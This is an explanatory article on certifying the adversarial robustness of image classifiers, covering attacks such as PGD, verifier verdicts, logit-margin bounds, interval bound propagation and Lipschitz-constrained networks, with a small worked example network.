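# Certifying adversarial robustness by bounding logit margins: how tight bounds decide verified accuracy

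## Adversarial examples, certificates and the accuracies reported

Robustness certification means proving that a neural network's prediction on a given input stays the same under every small change of a stated kind. It is part of the wider field of neural network verification, which tries to prove properties of trained networks. It is needed because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered very slightly so that the network gets them wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers.

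### Classifiers, logits and ReLU layers

A classifier assigns an input to one class from a fixed list. Many of the field's results are reported on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes, with a test set of 10,000 photographs. A network receives each photograph as a list of 3,072 numbers, three colour values per pixel, and computes ten scores called logits, one per class. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. Logits can be negative, so they are not probabilities.

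Each neuron in the layers between the input and the logits takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant, and then usually applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit). The ReLU is the function max(0, z), so a sum of 3 stays 3 and a sum of −2 becomes 0. ReLUs cause nearly all the difficulty of certifying such a network, because a small change to the input can switch some neurons off and others on, which makes the effect on the logits hard to follow. Without ReLUs, each logit would be a single weighted sum of the inputs, and anyone could work out the most damaging small change exactly.

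### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a wrong label of their choosing. They got AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, to label randomly chosen photographs "ostrich" by making changes that people could hardly see.

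Their comparison with random noise matters more for certification. They trained a small network, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. With pixel values from 0 to 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, but adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 reduced the network's accuracy on its training images to zero.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a weighted sum to explain why a small, deliberately chosen change can do much more harm than a larger random one. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 3,072 input values, where every weight has size 0.05 and each value can change by 0.03. If the values go up or down at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.08. Someone who knows the weights can choose each direction so that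 every change shifts the score the same way, for a total of 0.03 × 0.05 × 3,072, or about 4.6. A network can therefore pass any amount of random testing and still misclassify an input very close to the original.

### Perturbation sets, norms and the radius 8/255

A proof about "small changes" to an input must specify which changed inputs it covers. These form the perturbation set, which contains every input within a stated distance, called the radius, of the original. The distance is measured with a norm. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single value. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

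The most common radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the l-infinity norm. Digital images usually store each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get values between 0 and 1. One step on the original scale therefore becomes 1/255, and a radius of 8/255 (about 0.031) lets each value move up to 8 steps in either direction. A colour value of 120, for example, can become anything from 112 to 128. All 3,072 values in an image can change at once and independently. Even counting only whole steps, and ignoring the limits at 0 and 255, there are 17 to the power 3,072 possible images, a number with about 3,780 digits and far too many to check one by one.

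The choice of 8/255 as the perturbation limit is mostly custom. *SORA* (2026), a paper on training robust networks, adopts it because earlier work did, but uses 3/255 for a set of greyscale tissue images to avoid accidentally changing the true label. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) measured attacks at 8/255 with a standard score of perceptual difference and found an average of 0.067, compared with 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. A careful viewer could still spot the change in a minority of the images.

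Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls a norm ball "a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity". A norm ball makes the attacker's powers explicit, so that two people can argue about the same claim. However, a certificate covers only the stated set. A proof at 8/255 doesn't establish robustness at 9/255, or to rotating the picture by a few degrees. Radii in different norms can't be compared directly either. For example, a CIFAR-10 image with every value moved by 8/255 lies at an l2 distance of about 1.74 from the original.

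### Projected gradient descent, and what a failed attack means

An attack is a search through the perturbation set for an input that the network gets wrong. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of both attacking and training networks. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack. It repeats one update:

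$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Here L is the loss, a number that grows as the network does worse on the correct label y. The attack starts at a random point of the perturbation set and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for each value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. It moves every value by a small step α in the harmful direction. Then comes the projection Π, which brings the result back into the perturbation set. For the l-infinity norm this just means clipping: any value that has strayed more than 8/255 from the original goes back to the limit. After some number of rounds the attack stops, and it usually tries again from several other random points. (The older fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single large step.)

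A misclassified input found by PGD proves that the network is not robust over that perturbation set, and anyone can check this by running the network on the input. When PGD finds none, either the set contains no adversarial example or the search missed it. The search can miss one because the loss has many local peaks, and climbing from a given start may not reach the highest.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that other gradient-based searches would not do much better on those networks. They conceded that isolated peaks with a much higher loss might exist.

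PGD can fail badly on other networks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine published defences that claimed robustness without a proof. Seven of them owed their apparent robustness to gradients that were missing, random or otherwise useless to an attacker, so gradient-based searches got stuck. Attacks adapted to this broke six of the seven completely and the other one in part. But the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy under the new evaluation, close to the 46% they had reported.

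Attack results are sometimes close to the truth and sometimes worthless, and it is impossible to tell which from the number alone. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of useless gradients, such as a one-step attack beating a many-step one, and other researchers began to treat the list as a test that a defence could pass. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that the list does not catch every case, so a defence can pass it and still have useless gradients.

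### Verifiers: soundness, completeness and three verdicts

A verifier tries to prove that no adversarial example exists, instead of searching for one. It typically computes a lower bound on the correct class's logit margin over every other class that holds throughout the perturbation set. If this bound is positive, no allowed perturbation can change the prediction, and the input is certified.

Two properties describe what a verifier's answers are worth. A sound verifier never certifies an input that is not robust. A complete verifier decides every input if it gets enough time. From a safety perspective, *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) ranks these two above every other way of classifying verifiers. They are not equally important, though. A certificate from an unsound verifier is just another failed attack. A sound but incomplete verifier still gives certificates that hold; it merely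 gives fewer of them. (A program that answered "don't know" to every question would be perfectly sound.)

Deciding robustness exactly for ReLU networks is NP-complete, and the worst-case running time of every known method rises steeply as the network grows. As *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) explains, incomplete verifiers therefore replace the network with a simpler relaxation, which allows every output the network can produce and some that it can't. The worst case over the relaxation is at least as bad as the real worst case, so if it leaves the classification unchanged, the input is certified. If it doesn't, the network may not be robust at that input, or the relaxation may only have included a harmful output that the network can't produce.

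This leaves three possible verdicts on an input: certified, counterexample found, and undecided. The yearly competition for verifiers, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, calls these "unsat", "sat" and "unknown". Each problem file describes a counterexample, so "unsat" means that none exists. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and nothing for "unknown", but loses 150 for a wrong answer, a penalty that seems to reflect how much the field values soundness.

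SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant, first runs PGD. If PGD fails, it computes bounds with two incomplete methods, and if those don't suffice it returns "unknown". In the competition's main track it found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the 1,182 of the winner, α,β-CROWN, but it managed only 544 proofs, about a quarter of the winner's 1,982. Part of that gap has nothing to do with bounds, since SuperSimple produced results on 17 benchmarks and α,β-CROWN on 24, and not all the problems concern image classifiers. Still, the simple attack came much closer to the winner's total than the simple bounds did.

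### The ordering of the four accuracies

Research papers sum up these verdicts as percentages of a test set. Four such percentages matter, and they always stand in the same order:

verified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy ≤ clean accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Attack accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a given attack. Attack accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because the perturbation set includes the unaltered input, so any input that the network already misclassifies also counts as an error under attack.

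True robust accuracy is the share of inputs for which no member of the perturbation set causes an error, whether or not anyone can prove it. The share of inputs that an attack fails to break is at least as large, because no attack can break a robust input. It may be larger because the attack may miss some adversarial examples.

Verified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies as robust. If the verifier is sound, every input it certifies is robust, so verified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy. An unsound verifier may certify inputs that aren't robust, so its verified accuracy can exceed the robust accuracy.

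Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, also bound true robust accuracy from below by the certified share and from above by the share surviving PGD. They call the certified share "empirical robust accuracy", which a reader could easily mistake for accuracy under attack. They also describe a loose verifier as declaring a robust input "non-robust", and count this as a false negative. Strictly, such a verifier has only failed to certify the input, so the verdict is "undecided".

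Take an invented test set of 100 inputs. The network classifies 90 of them correctly, 70 survive the attack, and the verifier certifies 50.

| What happened to the input | Inputs | Robust? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before any change | 10 | No |
| Correct, but the attack found a counterexample | 20 | No |
| Correct, survived the attack, certified | 50 | Yes |
| Correct, survived the attack, not certified | 20 | Unknown |

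Clean accuracy is 90%, attack accuracy is 70% and verified accuracy is 50%. True robust accuracy is somewhere from 50% to 70% because 20% of inputs are undecided. Without any change to the network, a stronger attack might find counterexamples for some of these inputs and lower attack accuracy, while a tighter bound might certify some of them and raise verified accuracy.

The meaning of a verified accuracy therefore depends on how many of the undecided inputs are robust but were not certified because the bound was too loose. If all 20 are robust, the network is much better than its certificate suggests, and the remedy is a better verifier. If none are, the verifier has already certified every robust input, and only a better network would raise the verified accuracy.

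Verified accuracy can depend a lot on the verification method. Maleki and Adibi verified an MNIST network in several ways, and at most 48% of the inputs could be robust. A relaxation that needs little compute certified 14%, and one that needs more certified 22%. Trying the second wherever the first had failed brought the total to 36%. The second method did worse alone than one might expect because its solver sometimes failed to finish. The first method alone missed more than half of the inputs that the two together proved robust.

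Even the best current tools leave some inputs undecided. Ladner and colleagues give figures for two CIFAR-10 networks at radius 2/255, which α,β-CROWN checked with a limit of 1,000 seconds per input. The first has a clean accuracy of 83.54% and a verified accuracy of 66.04%, with 6.58% of the inputs undecided. The second, a wider version of the same design, has a clean accuracy of 85.37% and a verified accuracy of 60.28%, with 14.33% undecided. The first network's verified accuracy is almost six points higher, but some or all of the undecided inputs could also be robust. The first network's true robust accuracy is therefore between 66.04% and 72.62%, and the second's is between 60.28% and 74.61%, so the wider network may well be more robust.

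## Writing robustness as a bound on logit margins

To prove that the prediction never changes, a verifier has to bound a number, usually the difference between two logits.

### From an unchanged prediction to K − 1 margins

Write f_k(x) for the logit of class k at input x, and y for the correct class. The network predicts y at a perturbed input x′ when f_y(x′) is larger than every other logit, so that each difference f_y(x′) − f_j(x′) is positive. These differences are the margins. The prediction therefore stays at y over the whole perturbation set S exactly when

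$$\min_{x' \in S}\big(f_y(x') - f_j(x')\big) > 0 \quad \text{for every rival class } j \neq y.$$

The smallest of these minima is the worst-case margin. Only its sign matters, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. Since S includes the unaltered input, a positive worst-case margin means the prediction is both correct and robust.

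Whether a margin of zero counts as robust depends on how ties are handled. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) assigns a tied input to whichever class comes first in the list, so a zero margin would be safe against classes listed after the correct one but not against those listed before it. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) counts zero as safe. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) requires a strictly positive margin, which is the cautious choice because it guarantees robustness under any tie rule.

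A verifier rarely computes the exact worst-case margin, but a positive lower bound is enough to prove robustness. If it proves that the margin never falls below 0.2, the input is robust whether the true minimum is 0.2 or 3. If the best lower bound it can prove is −0.2, the input remains undecided. The bound gap is the worst-case margin minus the certified lower bound. The verifier can certify a robust input only if this gap is smaller than the input's worst-case margin, so inputs that are only just robust need the tightest bounds.

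With K classes, the correct class has K − 1 rivals, and each needs its own bound, so CIFAR-10 requires nine. All the bounds must be positive to certify an input, because an attack succeeds if any rival overtakes the correct class. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh, 2019) defines verified error as the share of inputs for which at least one of these bounds is not positive.

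They also use a weaker measure, "targeted verified error", which counts every pair of input and rival separately. The two measures can differ widely. If a verifier failed on exactly one of the nine rivals for every CIFAR-10 test image, the targeted verified error would be about 11%, but the verifier would not have certified any image. To judge a claimed certificate, readers need to know which measure the figure refers to.

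The size of a margin does not by itself show how robust a network is. As Zhang and colleagues point out, multiplying all of a network's logits by a constant also multiplies the margins, without making the network more robust. A bound of 5 on one network therefore does not necessarily indicate more robustness than a bound of 0.5 on another.

### An example network whose worst-case margin is 0.5

A network small enough to solve by hand makes it possible to compare a bound with the truth. It has three inputs. The values x1 and x2 are both 0 in the unperturbed input, and each can move anywhere within [−1, 1]. The third, x3, stays fixed at 2.5 and goes straight to the output layer. There are two hidden neurons:

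$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

The correct class has logit x3 + h1, and its only rival has logit 2·h1 + h2. Subtracting gives the margin:

$$(x_3 + h_1) - (2h_1 + h_2) = 2.5 - h_1 - h_2$$

At the unperturbed input both hidden neurons are 0, so the margin is 2.5. We consider each combination of the two ReLUs being on or off to find the worst case. Within each combination the margin is a linear function of x1 and x2, so its minimum is easy to find.

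| h1 | h2 | Margin in this case | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| on | off | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | 0.5, at x1 = 1, x2 = 1 |
| off | on | 2.5 − x1 + x2 | 0.5, at x1 = 1, x2 = −1 |
| on | on | 2.5 − 2·x1 | 0.5, wherever x1 = 1 |

The worst-case margin is 0.5, so the input is robust. Any method that proves a lower bound above 0 certifies the input, and no sound method can prove a lower bound above 0.5.

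### Output range analysis and separate logit ranges

An obvious way to compare two logits is to compute the range of each and check whether the ranges overlap. The phrase "output range analysis" goes back to Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017), whose preprint *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* became the conference paper *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks* (2018). Output range analysis takes a network and a polyhedral set of inputs, such as an l-infinity perturbation set, and computes an interval that contains every value an output can take and extends past the true range by at most a chosen tolerance at either end.

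The Sherlock tool finds the upper limit by alternating two searches. The first starts from a random input and follows the gradient until the output stops increasing. An exact solver then checks whether any input in the set gives an output that exceeds this value by more than the tolerance. If one does, Sherlock resumes the gradient search from that input. If none does, it has found the upper limit.

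The preprint applies this to an MNIST classifier and an image of a 5, in which a block of 5 by 10 pixels in the top left corner can vary. The logit for 5 stays between 9.62 and 13.4, and no other digit's logit exceeds 5.71. Even if the logit for 5 were at its lowest while another digit's was at its highest, the margin would be at least 3.91, so the image is robust to these changes.

The same test fails on the example network. Interval arithmetic, which the next section explains, shows that h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 2. The correct logit, x3 + h1, is therefore at least 2.5, and the rival logit, 2·h1 + h2, is at most 6. Subtracting gives a lower bound on the margin of 2.5 − 6 = −3.5, although the true margin never drops below 0.5.

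Much of this error comes from h1, which feeds both logits. The bound sets h1 to 0 when it minimises the correct logit and to 2 when it maximises the rival, although h1 has only one value at any input. Computing each logit's range exactly would not fix this. The rival's true maximum is 4 rather than 6, because h1 and h2 are never both 2, but the lower bound on the margin would still be 2.5 − 4 = −1.5. No input gives both values, because the correct logit is 2.5 only where h1 is 0 and the rival is 4 only where h1 is 2.

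This makes one statement in the 2017 preprint too strong. Dutta and colleagues write that a label is possible for some perturbed input "if and only if" the separate ranges allow its logit to be the highest. A certificate requires only the "only if" direction, which is correct. The "if" direction fails in the example, where the exact ranges are 2.5 to 4.5 for the correct logit and 0 to 4 for the rival. These ranges overlap, but the rival logit is never the highest.

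Later work kept the phrase "range analysis". For instance, *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2020) saves time by computing the range on a smaller network whose weights are intervals. Range analysis can certify robustness as long as the output it analyses is the margin.

### Folding the subtraction into the last layer

Making the margin an output is easy, because the last layer of a classifier is normally linear, and so is subtraction. In the example, each unit of h1 adds 1 to the correct logit and 2 to the rival, so it lowers the margin by 1. Subtracting the rival logit from the correct one before putting in any ranges gives a margin of 2.5 − h1 − h2. With h1 and h2 between 0 and 2 as before, the margin is at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5.

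The bound has risen from −3.5 to −1.5 with no new information about the hidden neurons. (It equals the bound from exact separate ranges only by coincidence.) It still doesn't certify the input, because it allows h1 and h2 to both be 2, even though h1 = 2 requires x2 = 1 and h2 = 2 requires x2 = −1. Removing the remaining gap of 2 requires a method that tracks how the hidden neurons depend on the inputs.

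In general, let h be the column of values that enter the last layer, W its weight matrix and b its constants, so the logits are Wh + b. Let c be a row vector with 1 in the position of the correct class, −1 in the position of the rival and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the logits by c picks out the margin:

$$f_y - f_j = c\,(Wh + b) = (cW)\,h + cb$$

The new weights cW are just the correct class's row of W minus the rival's row. In the example, with h1, h2 and x3 as the three entries of h,

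$$cW = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 2 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

which is −h1 − h2 + x3 again. To handle all the rivals together, stack their row vectors into a matrix C with K − 1 rows and use CW as the weights of a new last layer. The modified network has K − 1 outputs, one per margin. Since C depends on which class is correct, inputs with different labels need different last layers.

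Gowal and colleagues call this step "elision" of the last layer and prove that the resulting bound is at least as tight as the one from separate ranges. They argue that separate ranges allow any combination of logits within a box, including combinations that no values of the hidden neurons could produce. Bounding the margin from the hidden ranges excludes those combinations.

Their interval formulas also show how much the step gains. Suppose a hidden neuron's range has width r, and its weights into the correct and rival logits are w_y and w_j. If the weights have opposite signs, or one is zero, folding gains nothing from that neuron. If they have the same sign, folding raises the bound by r times the smaller weight in absolute value. In the example, only h1 feeds both logits, with weights 1 and 2 and a range of width 2, so the gain is 2 × 1 = 2, which is the whole difference between −3.5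 and −1.5. Without folding, the bound for a network with hundreds of neurons in its last hidden layer can lose a little through each neuron that pushes both logits in the same direction.

This step adds almost no computation, and it soon became routine. Salman and colleagues include it in their problem statement, and *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) assumes that C is already part of the last weight matrix. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) combines the logit differences with the last layer before computing any bounds. Gowal and colleagues allow the vector c to have any entries, so a verifier can bound any weighted sum of the outputs in the same way, including for properties other than robustness.

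### Why exact bounds are hard to compute

Solving the example exactly took four cases, but each additional ReLU can double that number, so n ReLUs can require 2ⁿ cases, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) note in *Reluplex*. They tested their verifier on networks for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system with 300 ReLUs each, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Reluplex can skip most of these in practice because many ReLUs do not affect the property being checked. Even so, finding the smallest harmful change to a single input of a network this size can take several hours, according to Salman and colleagues.

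Katz and colleagues also argued that the problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if we can quickly check a proposed solution. It is NP-complete if, in addition, every other problem in NP can be translated into it, so that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving all of them. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

Here the proposed solution is a counterexample, and running the network on it is a quick check. For the other half of the argument, Katz and colleagues translated a famous NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a ReLU network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. A clause whose three terms have the values q1, q2 and q3 becomes

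$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

The value computed for each clause is 1 if at least one of its terms is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up these values, so its output can reach m only if some choice of truth values satisfies all m clauses. Anyone who could quickly find the exact maximum of such a network's output could quickly solve 3-SAT.

However, the inputs can also take values between 0 and 1. If every variable is 0.5, the three terms of each clause add up to 1.5, and the network counts every clause as satisfied, whatever the formula is. To keep the inputs close to 0 or 1, Katz and colleagues added the expression ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε), for a very small ε, and required its value to lie between 0 and ε. But the expression is 0 at x = 0.5, so the requirement does not rule out that input.

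Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, identified this weakness in how the proof handles in-between values. They also found a gap in the other half of the proof, where Katz and colleagues had not shown that a counterexample can always be written down briefly enough to check quickly. They fixed both problems, so the result still holds, and showed that the problem remains NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

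Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Certification means deciding the opposite, whether every input in the set is safe, so it is coNP-complete, as *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) points out. A counterexample is therefore always short and easy to check, but nobody knows how to keep certificates short for every network.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove that approximating a ReLU network's maximum output within any multiplicative factor is also NP-hard. Having few inputs helps only to a limited extent. If 3-SAT takes exponential time, as is commonly conjectured, then for a network with a fixed number of layers, the time needed still grows like the number of neurons raised to a power proportional to the number of inputs.

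*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) tests mathematically whether hard-to-verify networks have weights so finely balanced that a little noise would make them easy to verify. It builds a one-hidden-layer network from a 3-SAT formula, using four ReLUs per clause, so that inputs between true and false never produce a higher output than the best true/false assignment. If that assignment leaves u of the formula's m clauses unsatisfied, the network's maximum output is exactly (m − u)/3.

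He then adds random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight and constant. If a formula is satisfiable, or if every assignment leaves at least a tenth of its clauses unsatisfied, the noise almost never changes the answer to the verification question. So no exact verifier can be fast on average over the noise for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly.

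These theorems concern worst-case networks, and Soltanalian says explicitly that his does not show that typical trained networks are hard. Gowal and colleagues found that a commercial solver, limited to ten minutes per image, could often give exact answers for moderately sized image classifiers. But unless all NP problems have fast solutions, a verifier that is always sound and fast must have a large bound gap on some networks.

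## Cheap first bounds: intervals and Lipschitz constants

The fastest lower bounds on a margin take about as much computation as running the network once or twice. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer. Lipschitz bounds use a limit on how fast the margin can change as the input changes. Both are very loose on most networks.

### Interval bound propagation step by step

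With an l-infinity radius of ε, each input value starts with an interval whose centre μ is the original value and whose radius r, half the interval's width, is ε. Gowal and colleagues carry these intervals through a linear layer with weights W and constants b by the rule

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where |W| is W with all its minus signs removed. The centre passes through the layer like an ordinary input. The radius needs absolute values because each incoming value may move in whichever direction pushes the neuron furthest, so a weight of −3 widens the interval as much as a weight of 3.

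For the ReLU, IBP applies the function to the two ends of the interval, μ − r and μ + r. An interval from −2 to 2 becomes 0 to 2, and one from −3 to −1 becomes the single value 0. This is valid because a ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, and the same step works for other functions with this property, such as the sigmoid.

In the example network, x1 and x2 both have centre 0 and radius 1. The calculation goes as follows:

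| Step | Centre | Radius | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 | −2 to 2 |
| x1 − x2 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 | −2 to 2 |
| h1 and h2, after the ReLU | 1 each | 1 each | 0 to 2 each |
| Margin, 2.5 − h1 − h2 | 2.5 − 1 − 1 = 0.5 | 1 + 1 = 2 | −1.5 to 2.5 |

The upper limit of 2.5 is correct, since the margin reaches it at the unperturbed input. The lower limit is the same −1.5 as in the previous section, so IBP leaves this robust input undecided.

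The rule needs two matrix multiplications per layer, so IBP takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network. Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, write IBP in terms of the lower and upper limits, which gives the same intervals but takes four multiplications per layer. IBP also needs little memory, since it can discard each layer's intervals once it has the next layer's. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, CROWN, a tighter method explained in the next section, needed more than 12 GB to verify one CIFAR-10 image on a small four-layer network.

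### The dependency problem

Every step in the table is exact on its own. The error comes from combining the ranges of h1 and h2 while ignoring that both depend on x1 and x2. This is the dependency problem of interval arithmetic. For example, x − x is always 0, but if x lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives x − x a range from −2 to 2.

The loss is easy to calculate when no ReLU changes state. Suppose both ReLUs in the example stayed on. The margin would be 2.5 − (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2), or 2.5 − 2·x1, because x2 cancels out. Write W₁ for the weights of the first layer and W₂ for those of the margin, (−1, −1). Multiplying the layers first and removing minus signs afterwards keeps the cancellation, while IBP removes the signs first and loses it:

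$$|W_2W_1| = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad |W_2|\,|W_1| = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

When each input can move by up to 1, the true radius of the margin is 2, but IBP gives 4. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, call the ratio of the true radius to the IBP radius the tightness, which is 0.5 here. A tightness of 1 means the intervals are exact, and a tightness near 0 means they are almost useless.

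For a two-layer network without ReLUs, the intervals are exact only if each input affects each output in the same direction through every hidden neuron. In the example, x1 lowers the margin through both neurons, but x2 lowers it through one and raises it through the other. This condition is restrictive. Mao and colleagues show that if such a network meets it and has ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights, only 19 of the 100 input-output effects can have freely chosen signs.

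Wide layers make things worse because they offer more paths that can cancel. With random weights and d hidden neurons, an input's true effect on an output is a sum of d terms with random signs, which typically grows like the square root of d. IBP adds up the absolute values, and that sum grows like d. The tightness therefore falls like 1/√d. Mao and colleagues calculate a tightness of about 0.056 at a width of 500, so the intervals are about 18 times too wide. (Putting a ReLU between the two layers improves this by a factor of about 1.4.)

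Depth is more damaging, because the losses multiply. Mao and colleagues prove that every two layers multiply the tightness of a random linear network by at most the two-layer factor. With six layers of width 500, the tightness is at most 0.056 cubed, so the intervals are more than 5,000 times too wide.

Training does not remove the problem unless it aims at tight intervals. Mao and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with PGD attacks and measured a tightness of 0.001 when the training radius was 2/255 and 0.007 when it was 8/255. These figures are for perturbations too small to switch any ReLU, but on a small MNIST network, figures computed the same way stayed within about 2% of the exact values up to a radius of 0.1. If a tightness of 0.001 applies to the margin and an input is robust out to 2/255, IBP can certify it only out to about a thousandth of that distance.

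Those networks had been trained against attacks. For ordinarily trained networks, *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, describes the IBP bounds as trivial. It also reports that in networks of more than about ten layers, errors build up so much that even the tighter relaxations of the same family certify nothing useful. But when Mao and colleagues trained the same four-layer design on IBP's own bounds, the tightness rose to 0.80 at 2/255 and 0.98 at 8/255. IBP's looseness therefore depends heavily on the weights, and the right training can remove most of it.

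### Lipschitz constants, global and local

A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by some distance never changes the output by more than L times that distance. If the margin m has constant L, then everywhere within radius ε of the input x,

$$m(x') \ge m(x) - L\varepsilon$$

The input is certified if m(x) is larger than Lε. Computing m(x) takes one run of the network, so the only difficulty is finding a valid L that is not too large.

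The easy way to bound the network's Lipschitz constant is to multiply the layers' constants, since each layer can stretch a change by at most its own constant. In the l-infinity norm, a linear layer's constant is the largest row sum of |W|. In the example, this is 2 for the first layer and 2 for the last, counting only the inputs that can move. A ReLU has constant 1. The product is 4, so the bound on the margin is 2.5 − 4 × 1 = −1.5, the same as IBP's.

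The two methods agree partly by coincidence, but both also miss the same cancellation of x2. In the l-infinity norm, the product can never give a tighter bound than IBP, because it keeps one number per layer while IBP keeps limits for each neuron. The true Lipschitz constant is 2. When only h1 is on, the margin is 2.5 − x1 − x2, which falls by 2 when both inputs rise by 1, and no other case is steeper. This constant gives a margin bound of 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, which is exactly the worst-case margin, so the input is certified.

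The exact Lipschitz constant gives an exact answer here because the margin falls at its steepest rate all the way from the unperturbed input to the corner x1 = x2 = 1. If the margin fell steeply at first and then levelled off, the bound would be too low even with the exact constant, because it applies the steepest rate over the whole distance.

A Lipschitz constant can be global, valid for every possible input, or local, valid only within one perturbation set. The local constant is never larger and is sometimes much smaller. Suppose the unperturbed input were x1 = −2 and x2 = 0, with a radius of 0.5. Both ReLUs would stay off, so the margin would stay at 2.5 and the local constant would be 0. The global constant of 2 would give a bound of only 1.5. But a global constant has to be computed only once per network, while a local one has to be recomputed for each input.

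Finding the exact constant is NP-hard, as *LiST* (2026) notes, which is why the product is common. Better estimates exist, and *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports lowering the bound on the constant from 35.45 to 13.58 on CIFAR-10. For the same margin, that would make the certified radius 2.6 times as large.

### Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1

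One can also build a network whose Lipschitz constant is known from the start, instead of estimating it after training. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) describe ten years of such designs in *Lipschitz Thinking*. Nearly all use the l2 norm and give every layer a constant of at most 1, so the product of these constants is also at most 1.

In the l2 norm, the constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the most that it can stretch any vector. If the logits together have constant L, the certified radius is

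$$\frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

The factor √2 accounts for the most harmful change, which lowers the correct logit and raises the rival logit by the same amount. With L = 1, certifying the common l2 radius of 36/255 requires a margin of about 0.2.

Brau and colleagues compare an ordinary network, ResNet-56, with a 1-Lipschitz one on the same CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network has a large margin, 10.2, but it drops to zero within an l2 distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network's certified radius of about 0.24 requires a margin of only about 0.34.

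A Lipschitz constant of 1 is not enough by itself, because a network could satisfy it by shrinking every signal, which would also shrink the margins and leave the certificates close to zero. The product of the layer constants should also be close to the network's real constant. It usually isn't, because consecutive layers rarely stretch the same direction most. For example, if one layer multiplies its first value by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse, each has a spectral norm of 10 and the product is 100. But together the two layers leave every input unchanged, so their real constant is 1.

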